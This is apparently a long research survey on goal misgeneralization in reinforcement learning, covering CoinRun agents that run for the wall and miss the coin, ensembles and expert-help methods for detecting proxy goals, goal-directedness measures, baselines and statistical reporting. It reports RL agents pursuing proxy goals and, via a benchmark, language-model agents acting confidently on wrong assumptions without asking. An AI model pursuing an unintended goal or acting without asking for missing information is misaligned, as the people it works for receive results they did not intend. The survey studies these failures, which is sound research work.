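The epistemic POMDP could in principle also cover uncertainty about the goal. Ordinary CoinRun training is consistent with an environment that gives 10 points for touching the coin and with one that gives 10 points for reaching the end wall. An agent that considered both possible could use the same process of elimination as in the guessing game, by touching the coin first and continuing to the wall only if the episode did not end. LEEP does not produce this behavior, because it represents uncertainty by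 resampling the training levels. The coin is beside the wall in every level, so the two goals are just as hard to tell apart in each resampled set.

Resampling could matter if the training set included a few distinguishing levels. Suppose 2 of the 200 levels have a misplaced coin, and each member draws 200 levels with replacement. Each member has about a 13% chance of training on neither, so the members could end up with different goals. But LEEP's penalty would then push them back toward a common policy, and that policy might not go for the coin.

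### When different seeds would disagree

For an ensemble to reveal a proxy goal, some of its members must have learned something else. This depends on how strongly the training setup favors one goal. If a share $q$ of training runs produces the less common goal, the chance that an ensemble of $m$ agents contains at least one such agent is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.5$, roughly the split Ramanauskas and Şimşek found between red and green lines, an ensemble of ten agents will almost certainly include some that pursue each goal. But it would have only about a 2% chance of including an agent as rare as the one capable outlier they found among 512. In CoinRun, where the failure recurred with every seed researchers tried, the chance may be even lower.

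Small details of the environment can change the split. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones, their agents' choices between the yellow gem and a red line became much more like their choices between the gem and a green line. They think the textures had affected some color channels more than others. A designer usually doesn't know in advance how evenly balanced the available cues are.

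An ensemble can also contain both goals without triggering a warning. Suppose each of ten agents is equally likely to have learned either of two goals that lie in opposite directions. At least six agents, enough for a consensus under ExpGen's Maze setting, will share a goal in about 75% of such ensembles. At least eight will share one in about 11%. A higher threshold therefore detects different goals more often, but it also interrupts the agents more often over harmless differences, such as two equally short routes.

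Another difficulty is that policies disagree only when their goals require different actions, whereas reward classifiers can disagree as soon as a frame shows the character at a coin far from the wall. An agent heading for a coin straight ahead and an agent heading for the end of the level will both run right until they reach the coin. If the coin is on a ledge, the policies may disagree for only a few steps, and a system that takes a majority vote could pass the coin in that time.

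Disagreement between policies is thus most useful when the members have learned different goals, the goals soon require different actions, and the members otherwise agree about how to play. Training the members on different kinds of input, or with different networks, might make this more likely than changing only the seed. The three studies do not test whether these changes lead members to learn different goals.

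### Asking an expert about a moved coin

An agent can also ask for help when its signals suggest something is unusual. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun with an agent trained on ordinary levels and an "expert" agent trained with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked, the expert chose its action for that step. The game did not penalize requests, so the team compared methods by how often the agent got the coin when it asked equally often.

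Five of the signals came from the agent's choice of action. For example, the agent could ask when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, or when its probabilities were spread too evenly across the actions. The team set the thresholds from the agent's values on ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask on about 20% of steps on those levels.

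All five signals helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the far right wall, and rarely when it encountered the misplaced coin. This is expected of an agent that has learned to go right. If it gives running right a probability of 0.95 as it passes the coin, its action is nearly certain even though its goal is wrong. At the wall, where every successful training episode had ended, it no longer has a familiar action to take. The expert can still lead it back from there, but in a more dangerous task the mistake might already be irreversible.

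Trinh's team then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations close to a central point and flags those that land far from it as anomalies. One version used the raw screen and barely outperformed the five action signals. Another used features from the agent's next-to-last layer and did better, but the team found no correlation between its requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

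Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, worked significantly better than the five action signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests spread the expert's help across the level, so that some of it comes before the agent has passed the coin. Because random requests can work this well, an improvement over no help is weak evidence that an agent has recognized its problem.

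Trinh's team trained two networks on moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should act. Both outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone, but only the one that took the screen as input responded to the coin.

| Signal | When the agent asked | Did it notice the moved coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Five measures of certainty about the action | Mostly at the far right wall | Rarely |
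| Deep SVDD on the agent's features | Throughout the level | No correlation found |
| Random requests | Throughout the level | No |
| Network trained on moved-coin levels, using the agent's features | Mostly near ledges | Apparently not |
| Network trained on moved-coin levels, using the screen | When a coin was present | Yes |

The successful network had trained on the change it was supposed to detect, an advantage that a real system would usually lack. Reward classifiers that disagree about the coin and the wall might provide a better signal without needing rewards from the new levels. An agent could ask for help when one classifier predicts a reward and another does not. Trinh's team did not test this, and it would depend on the classifiers having learned the right concepts.

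### Deciding whether help is worth the cost

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that penalizes the agent for each step the expert takes, since an expert's time is rarely free. The penalty is a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert usually earns 8 points in 80 steps, its average is 0.1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ each step of help reduces the agent's reward by 0.05. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that leaves everything to the expert ends up with about zero reward.

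The agent never meets the expert in training, so its designer has to choose a method and a threshold without seeing the agent and expert work together. Danesh and colleagues simulate the pairing on the training levels, using a less-trained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods chosen this way were collectively the best in 14 of 19 environments. But no single method was the best in more than three, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

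Performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments with a request policy trained directly on the test levels. The methods' main weakness therefore seems to be their simple rules, more than the rehearsal. In 15 environments, these trained policies also did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, which fits the result with the moved coin.

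In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, the levels get harder but the coin doesn't move. The results therefore concern missing skills more than wrong goals, and the rehearsal has the same limitation. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a fully trained agent that heads for the wall looks like a perfect expert, and its less-trained copy fails because it plays badly. The rehearsal would therefore not favor a rule that requests help when the coin is misplaced.

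A more principled rule, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), is to defer when the system's own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. High uncertainty alone does not justify deferring, since the expert may be no better. The rule works only if the system estimates its loss correctly. Suppose an agent passing the coin expects a loss of 0.05, the expert's expected loss is 0.02, and the penalty for asking is 0.1. The agent will not ask, even if its real loss by the intended goal is close to 1. The same paper points out that help is most useful before an agent commits itself, which is another reason a request at the far wall comes too late.

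Language-model agents have a related weakness. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and tests whether they ask for it. In April 2026, frontier models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Most of the models failed by confidently acting on a wrong assumption. These failures come from missing information and not necessarily from a proxy goal, but in both cases the agent does not recognize that it needs to ask.

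The benchmark's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask for help by rewarding it for asking the necessary questions without too many others. The model got better at both asking and completing tasks, including in domains it had not trained on. The training tasks had known gaps, so teaching a CoinRun agent to ask about a misplaced coin in the same way would require levels with misplaced coins. If those levels also had correct rewards, the agent could learn to get the coin without asking.

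## Measuring which goal an agent pursues, and against what baseline

The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin depends on its skill and luck as well as its goal. To interpret this share, a researcher needs a way to tell goal-directed behavior from aimless behavior, and an estimate of how often an agent that ignores the coin would run into it anyway.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It describes the same system both as a device, which follows a rule that gives an action for each observation, and as an agent, which is assumed to have a goal and to usually take the best available action for reaching it.

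Some systems are much easier to describe by how they work, and others by a goal they pursue. Physics explains the path of a falling stone, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain why the path is a parabola. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the current board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "turn on the heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

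To choose between the descriptions, an observer works out how probable the system's actions are under each and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory of recorded observations and actions, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the actions averaged over all candidate goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is their probability averaged over all candidate devices. The formula gives the agent and device descriptions equal prior probability.

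The calculation for a single goal allows for mistakes. It assumes that the system takes a best action with some fixed but unknown probability, and it averages over all values of that probability. Suppose there are four possible moves, exactly one of them is best at each of $T$ steps, and the system makes the best move $m$ times. The probability of its moves is then

$$p(\tau \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}\,3^{\,T-m}}$$

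For example, a mouse walks 20 steps to the corner of a maze. All 20 moves are best for reaching the corner, but only 18 are best for reaching the cheese. The formula gives 1/21 for the corner and 1/35,910 for the cheese, so the other two moves make the path 1,710 times more probable if the mouse was heading for the corner than if it was heading for the cheese. If every move had been best for both, the path would have been no evidence either way.

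Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four colored balloons. The method classified running in circles and following walls as the behavior of a device, although an observer might say that a triangle following walls wanted to avoid them. It still classified a 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away as the behavior of an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule would rarely have found it.

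### The grid-world test

Langosco and colleagues made this calculation half of their definition. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its trajectories in the new environment fit an agent better than a device and its reward there is low. To check the first half, they generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid world. They used simple rules to imitate each kind of behavior, without training a network. The candidate goals were all the squares the agent could reach, plus the intended goal wherever it was.

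The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual environment: takes the shortest path to the goal's fixed position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: the goal moves, but the path leads to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
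| Capability failure: moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: the goal moves, and the path leads to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path is about 8 million times more probable for an agent than for a device. The evidence from the capability failure is much weaker, at about 14 to 1 in favor of a device, because neither description fits random moves well.

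The path that ignores the moved goal is as likely to be an agent's as the path that finds it. This half of the definition therefore detects competence, and researchers need the reward to show that the competence was misdirected. To find out which goal the agent was pursuing, they would have to compare individual goals, as in the mouse example. Orseau and colleagues did this step by step for one path, and the target became certain only after the triangle had entered the grid's middle corridor.

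That path also shows how much the result depends on the candidate explanations. The triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for a change of goal, they got 30.3 for an agent and 64.5 for a device. When they assumed a single goal, the agent's figure rose to 92.1, and the device became the better explanation. Langosco's team did not allow for changes of goal, so its version of the test might misclassify an agent that runs to the far wall and then comes back for the coin.

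### Why the test does not scale

The calculation requires the best action for every candidate goal in every situation, which is easy to compute on a grid of a few hundred squares. In CoinRun, the nearest equivalent would be to train a separate agent for each goal. Langosco's team needed 30 hours of GPU time for a training run, so 100 candidate goals would take 3,000 hours, and the resulting agents would still only approximate the best actions.

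It is also unclear which goals to include. In a grid world, the squares are a natural list of goals. A list for CoinRun might include touching the coin, reaching the wall, moving right and ending the episode quickly, and the result would depend on the weight given to each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful set of weights is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable. They add that systems with several agents do not fit the division into agents and devices.

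Devices raise a similar problem. A device in the grid world observes only what kind of square is in front of it, so a short table can list all its responses. CoinRun has too many possible images for such a table, so a researcher would have to summarize them first. If the summary included "obstacle ahead", the rule "jump at obstacles and otherwise run right" would be about as simple as the goal "get to the right-hand end". CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, would then be a borderline case like the thermostat.

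*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a later measure that needs no list of devices. It starts from one known utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. For each average score that a policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves it. The measure is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. It is meant to capture how likely the system's performance on that utility function is to be accidental.

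A researcher could apply this measure to "get the coin" and "reach the wall" separately, without listing every other goal. But finding the most random policies still requires solving the game, at least approximately. An agent that consistently did as badly as possible could also get a high value, so the researcher would have to check whether the agent was seeking the coin or avoiding it.

### What counts as low reward

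The other half of Langosco and colleagues' definition is less precise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that it doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Researchers have used several reference points, including the best possible performance, the worst possible performance, doing nothing and acting at random.

How well the standard CoinRun agent appears to do depends on the baseline. It gets a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, which is far below what a perfect player would achieve but far above the result of doing nothing. Doing nothing would score zero, because the character would stand at the start until time ran out. Marklund and colleagues consider random actions an unreliable baseline because they are nearly harmless in some environments and destructive in others.

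Their own scale is designed to identify catastrophes. Its upper end is the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Its lower end is the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In one example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic. No CoinRun agent can do harm by this standard, because none can score below zero. The agent that followed a bad guide from one wrong sphere to the next could do harm, because it lost points it would have kept by standing still.

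The most useful baseline for judging a remedy for goal misgeneralization is a capable agent with an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues used a version of this baseline in an early draft but abandoned it because its value depends on what such an agent achieves in a given environment. That dependence is a drawback in a general definition of catastrophe, but less of one in a particular game, where researchers can measure what the agent achieves.

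### Three estimates of accidental success

The accidental success rate is how often an agent that ignores the intended goal reaches it anyway. Langosco and colleagues estimated it for CoinRun by making the coin invisible, and plotted the result without stating the number in the text. The advantage is that the agent keeps all its skills and can collect the coin only by chance. But in training the agent always had a visible coin near the end wall, so not seeing one could change how it behaves there.

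Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same idea in their small mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. If an agent tested with a gem and a line heads for the gem in a share $q$ of mazes and for the line in the rest, it should reach the gem first in a share $0.2 + 0.6q$. A result of 65% then means it was heading for the gem in 75% of mazes.

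The 20% figure applies only to these mazes, which measure 5 by 5 squares and have no dead ends. The original mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, and in a larger maze the route to one object may be less likely to pass through the other.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measure capability separately, as the average number of steps an agent takes to reach an object. They note that this average can be misleading, because an agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck in the others could average 200, although they rarely saw this happen.

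Armstrong and colleagues estimated accidental success in CoinRun with their right-moving script, which got the coin in 55.50% of levels. This is too low a baseline for a trained agent because the script cannot detect monsters or lava. When it dies, it misses any coin farther along, while a trained agent that also ignores coins would survive to run into some of them.

Suppose each level has four sections with a deadly obstacle at the end of each. The coin is equally likely to be in any section, and a player that reaches the coin's section has a 60% chance of running into it. A player that dies at 5% of obstacles gets the coin in 55.6% of levels, and one that dies at 1% gets it in 59.1%. With these invented numbers, the two players score almost exactly what the script and the standard agent scored, although neither player tries to get the coin.

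The real script probably dies more often than the one in the example. The example script would survive all four obstacles in 81% of levels, but the blind policy in the Procgen study scored only about half the maximum on ordinary CoinRun. If the real script does die more often, the standard agent's small lead suggests that the agent runs into fewer of the coins it passes than the script does, perhaps because the agent jumps less. A script can therefore differ from a trained agent in its route as well as in how often it survives.

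### The CoinRun scores again

Armstrong and colleagues describe their best result as a "more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". The ACE agent, whose reward hypothesis a person had chosen, got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.20 percentage points above the script. The standard agent was 3.63 points above the script, so the ACE agent's margin was about 4.5 times as large.

On the same scores, the ACE agent was 12.57 percentage points above the standard agent. It missed 28.30% of coins, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, so it collected 21% more coins and missed 31% fewer. This is a substantial improvement, but "four-fold" might lead a reader to expect a much larger one.

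The ratio is sensitive to the choice of floor:

| Assumed floor | Standard agent above floor | ACE agent above floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.13 | 71.70 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.13 | 21.70 | 2.4 |
| 55.50% (the script) | 3.63 | 16.20 | 4.5 |
| 58% | 1.13 | 13.70 | 12.1 |
| 59.13% (the standard agent) | 0 | 12.57 | Undefined |

The two agents differ by 12.57 points in every row. As the floor approaches the standard agent's score, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. A more realistic floor than the script would therefore have made the claim sound even more impressive, even though the agents played the same way.

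Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent may plausibly beat the script only because it has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, its 3.63-point lead reflects survival skills, not pursuit of the coin. The ratio then compares the ACE agent's whole lead over the script with the benefit of those skills.

Small denominators also make a ratio imprecise. With 50,000 test levels for each player, chance differences between levels give the ratio a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9 to 5.3, not counting variation between training runs. The interval for the 12.57-point difference is only about 0.6 points either way.

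The scores cannot be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who counted how often an agent missed the coin and still reached the end. According to Armstrong and colleagues, one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The new method treats all failures alike, so the 28.30% of levels in which the ACE agent failed could include deaths, getting stuck and running past the coin. Some of the ACE agent's gain could also come from dying less often.

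A net gain can also include losses on some levels. If both agents played the same levels, the ACE agent must have succeeded where the standard agent failed in at least 12.57% of them. But it could have done so in as many as 40.87%, while failing in 28.30% where the standard agent got the coin. Level-by-level results would show the actual figures.

### An adjusted score

A score is easier to interpret if 0 stands for an agent that ignores the coin and 1 for an agent that plays as well as possible:

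$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Researchers often scale game scores similarly, setting the average score from random actions to 0 and a human player's score to 1. Here, 0 represents the accidental success rate.

The ceiling for CoinRun should be close to 100%, because Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that an agent with enough training can play almost optimally in all levels. Misplaced coins may be somewhat harder to reach, and no score for an agent trained to get them appears in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. With an illustrative ceiling of 95%, the adjusted scores are:

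| Agent | Floor of 50% | Floor of 55.50% (the script) | Floor of 59.13% (the standard agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Prudent agent | 34% | 25% | 18% |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 48% | 41% | 35% |

The ACE agent's adjusted score stays between 35% and 48% while the ratio ranges from 2.4 to infinity. The score also depends on the ceiling. With the script as the floor, a ceiling of 90% raises the score to 47%, and a ceiling of 100% lowers it to 36%. With the standard agent as the floor and a ceiling of 100%, the score is 31%, the same as the reduction in missed coins.

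An agent would get an adjusted score of 41% if it played perfectly for the coin in 41% of levels and ignored it in the others. An agent that always went for the coin but played badly could get the same score. The adjustment removes luck from the comparison, but it can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

The adjusted score is negative when an agent's success rate falls below the accidental rate. This would happen if the agent always avoided the coin or lost its skills during extra training. Setting negative scores to zero would hide that a remedy had made things worse.

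### Controls that would isolate the ensemble's effect

The ACE agent differed from the standard agent in more than its reward hypothesis, since it also practiced for 100,000 steps in levels with misplaced coins. To find out what produced the gain, researchers could change one part of the procedure at a time:

| Control | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Give the standard agent 100,000 more steps in the same new levels, with a reward for reaching the wall | The effect of extra practice without a new goal |
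| Replace ACE with an ordinary ensemble of two classifiers | Whether the classifiers have to be trained to disagree |
| Replace ACE with DivDis or D-BAT | Whether ACE works better than other disagreement training |
| Pick one of the two reward hypotheses at random | The value of the person's choice |
| Train on the true reward for the same 100,000 steps | How much the agent loses by learning from an estimated reward |

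The first control is the most important because it would provide a better baseline than either the script or the standard agent. If the practiced agent got the coin in 64% of levels, for example, ACE and the human choice would account for only 7.70 of the 12.57 points.

The last control would provide a matching ceiling. If training on the true reward for 100,000 steps raised the score only to 75%, the ACE agent would have achieved 7.70 of a possible 11 points, for an adjusted score of 70%. Better controls could therefore raise the method's adjusted score above the 41% calculated from the script, even though the measured gain would be smaller. A much longer training run on the true reward would provide a different ceiling, showing what is possible in the game itself.

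The ordinary ensemble should use the same images and unlabeled frames. If both its members learn to detect the wall, the person will have no good option, and the agent should perform about as well as one that only practiced. If one member happens to learn the coin, disagreement training was unnecessary. With DivDis or D-BAT, a poor result could mean that the method assumes the wrong mix rate for CoinRun, so the researchers should also record how well each head recognizes the coin.

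The existing scores allow a rough guess at how a random choice would perform. If an agent trained on the wall hypothesis did as well as the standard agent, a coin toss between the hypotheses would score 65.42% on average, the mean of 59.13% and 71.70%. The prudent agent also scored 65.42%. On these assumptions, maximizing the average of the two hypotheses was no better on average than picking one at random, although it avoided the risk of ending up entirely with the wrong one.

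### Levels that leave less to chance

Researchers can also design levels in which accidental success is rare. For example, they could start the character in the middle of a CoinRun level and put the coin to its left, with a clear path between them. An agent that only runs right would almost never get the coin, so the floor would be close to zero and the score would need little adjustment.

Such levels also require fewer tests. With 100 ordinary test levels per agent, a difference of 12.57 points is less than two standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But if a right-moving agent gets a coin placed behind the start in 1 level out of 100, an agent that gets it in 30 is clearly doing something different.

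Failure is harder to interpret than success in these levels. An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun has little reason to practice running left, so it might fail because it lacks the skill. Under the standard Shah and colleagues proposed, the agent would count as capable if a little more training were enough for it to run left well. A researcher could check this by training the agent on levels with a different reward to the left, so that it learned to turn around without learning anything about coins.

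Researchers could also keep the usual levels but leave out those in which success is weak evidence of the agent's goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly removed dead ends from the original mazes, because a dead end can make it impossible to reach one object without going over the other. In CoinRun, researchers could have the standard agent play each level several times with an invisible coin and keep only the levels in which the agent rarely or never touched the coin. One attempt per level would not be enough, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random may miss a coin once and hit it the next time.

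The invisible coin is also useful for testing the improved agent. If the ACE agent's score fell from 71.70% to about 59% when the coin was invisible, its advantage would depend on seeing the coin. If its score stayed near 70%, the agent might have learned to survive longer or to cover more of each level. Replacing the coin with another small object would show whether the agent had learned to pursue coins or anything that stands out from the background.

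Armstrong and colleagues' example of the agent that jumped over the coin and came back suggests counting how often each agent turns around after passing a coin. Researchers could record separately how often it dies, gets stuck or stays at the wall, then move the coin farther from the direct route to see how long a detour the agent will make. An agent that merely bumps into coins should stop getting them once they are off its path, while one that pursues them should keep getting them until the detour becomes too long or dangerous.

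The results may differ from one kind of level to another. Shah and colleagues note that, because their definition of a goal depends on the environment, no single "revealed objective" best describes a system's behavior everywhere. An agent might turn back for a coin that is still on the screen but ignore one that has scrolled out of view. The cause could be its memory rather than its goal, which researchers could test by showing it the whole level.

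## Comparing methods across games, training runs and tuning

Armstrong and colleagues compared four agents in one game. Researchers who study generalization in Procgen usually report an average over all 16 games, which can look like broad progress even when most of the gain comes from two games. The average also depends on how many times they trained each agent and how much effort they put into tuning it.

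### One score for 16 games

In the most common setting, agents train for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels and then play unseen levels from the full range. The hard setting is less uniform. Cobbe and colleagues trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps, while *Impoola* (2025), a study of average pooling in image-based agents, describes a protocol with 1,000 levels and 100 million steps.

The highest possible score is 10 in Maze and 40 in BigFish, so a plain average would give BigFish too much weight. Cobbe and colleagues therefore normalize each game's score $R$:

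$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The minimum is the score of the blind policy, trained on blanked-out images. For most games, the maximum is the highest possible score. That score is hard to work out for StarPilot and FruitBot, so their maximum is the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps.

Scores in easy Maze are normalized using a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 10. Zisselman and colleagues report test scores of 5.6 for PPO and 8.3 for ExpGen, their ensemble with an exploration policy, which normalize to 0.12 and 0.66. In Heist, PPO trained on 200 levels did worse on new levels than a blind policy would, scoring 2.4 against a minimum of 3.5, for a normalized score of −0.17.

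Applying the formula to the team's results for all 16 games gives these summaries:

| Summary of normalized test scores | PPO | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 16 games | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mean without Maze and Heist | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Median of the 16 games | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Interquartile mean of the 16 games | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Maze and Heist provide about 77% of the gain in the mean. Cobbe and colleagues defended the mean, arguing that the games are similarly difficult, so a few of them should not dominate it. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by the organizers of a Procgen competition, repeats the argument. Similar difficulty keeps a few games from dominating the scores, but a few games can still account for most of the difference between two methods.

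The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is meant to resist outliers, but from PPO to ExpGen it rises more than the ordinary mean. Maze and Heist are among PPO's four worst games and ExpGen's four best, so the interquartile mean excludes them for both methods. Their move from the bottom to the top still changes the middle group, replacing Plunder and Leaper with BossFight and Miner, where both methods do fairly well. The median has the same problem. A better check is the median of the per-game gains, which is only 0.04.

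Some papers divide each score by PPO's instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against averaging such ratios because a small fraction of the games can dominate the result. For example, IDAAC, a method that separates the policy from the critic and discourages the policy from relying on irrelevant features, scores 18.5 in BigFish against PPO's 2.9. BigFish alone accounts for about 45% of IDAAC's average improvement over PPO across the 16 games. When scores are normalized by the minimum and maximum, it accounts for about 13%.

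The choice of games can matter even more. Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP, their linked ensemble, on four games with large gaps between training and test scores. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) ran most of its experiments on six games chosen for the same reason. When Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on the full suite, its mean normalized score was 0.14 above PPO's on the original four games but 0.15 below it on all 16. LEEP also did badly on the training levels of several other games, scoring 1.9 in Miner against PPO's 11.3, so it had not learned to play them. Zisselman and colleagues used settings from LEEP's developers, which may not have suited those games.

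### More levels or more training runs

Testing on many levels measures one trained agent precisely. The standard CoinRun agent of Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, which has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5913 \times 0.4087}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points. This figure covers only the choice of levels and tells us nothing about an agent trained from another random seed.

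If researchers train $N$ agents and test each on $L$ levels, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{p(1-p)}{NL}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. More levels shrink only the second term. In the ExpGen experiments, PPO's score on ordinary CoinRun levels had a standard deviation of 0.2 out of 10 between runs, or about 2 percentage points. If scores with moved coins vary as much, one agent tested on 50,000 levels gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the method. Ten agents tested on only 500 levels each give 0.9 points, with a tenth as many test episodes.

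The ACE agent beat the standard agent by 12.57 points. With one training run of each and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.8, so the gain would be convincing. With a standard deviation of around 4.4 points, the gain would be only two standard errors and no longer convincing. Variation that large is possible, because training on ordinary levels does little to determine what an agent does about a misplaced coin. PPO's standard deviation was 2.2 out of 10 in Leaper, and in some mazes the random seed alone changed which object an agent pursued.

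Each new training run of a method with several stages should repeat every stage. With ACE, that means exploring new levels, training new reward hypotheses and asking a person to choose between them again before training the agent. If researchers reused a successful pair of hypotheses, they would miss the runs in which ACE failed to separate the coin from the wall.

### What Agarwal's team found

Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning papers typically use 3 to 10 training runs per game and often compare averages without any measure of uncertainty. To see how unreliable this is, they trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs and recalculated the results. Using the median score, they needed 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement, but they needed far fewer using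 the interquartile mean.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean of individual runs with a stratified bootstrap interval. With 16 games and 10 runs of each, there are 160 normalized scores, and the interquartile mean averages the middle 80. To form the interval, a program randomly draws 10 runs with replacement from each game's 10, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the interquartile mean from all the games. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With three runs per game, the interval tends to be too narrow.

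Even a good interval covers only variation between training runs. The procedure resamples runs within each game but not the games, so we can't use it to infer whether a gain would carry over to a game outside the sixteen tested.

Another of their measures is the probability of improvement. For each of $M$ games, they estimate the chance $p_m$ that a run of one method beats a run of its rival, and then average the results:

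$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

Agarwal and colleagues compared six Procgen methods, including PPO and IDAAC, using 10 runs per game. For each claim that one method was better than another, they calculated the probability that the first would beat the second. Several of the claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely. UCB-DrAC, which trains on altered images, had a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which replays selected levels.

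A probability of improvement in this range can still reflect a real gain. If a method wins every comparison in two games and is even with its rival in the other 14, its probability of improvement is (2 × 1 + 14 × 0.5)/16, or about 56%. A method with a small advantage in every game could get the same figure. Zisselman and colleagues report 60% for ExpGen built on IDAAC against IDAAC alone, and attribute it to large gains in several difficult games and similar scores elsewhere. Readers need the results for each game to tell whether a gain is concentrated in a few games or spread across all of them.

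Testing each game separately risks false positives. If a method has no effect in any of 16 games, and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of appearing significant, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. With only a few runs, a real effect may also fail to reach significance.

### Who chose the settings, and on which levels

A new method can also outperform a baseline because its developers tuned it more carefully. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined this for image classifiers that are trained on several sources of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on a new source. It compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training examples.

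Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same networks, the same image augmentation for each dataset and a random search over 20 settings. They repeated the whole study, including the search, three times because a method could otherwise win through a lucky search, and trained 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% over seven datasets and the best specialized method averaged 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because they used a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They point out that some of the specialized methods might improve with the same techniques.

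The data used to choose the settings can change which method wins. On one set of colored digits, where the relation between color and label differs between sources, the researchers compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every source:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
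| Held-out examples from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only in the last row. That advantage would be useful only if developers could find good settings without labels from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers should clearly warn readers when results were tuned on the test source.

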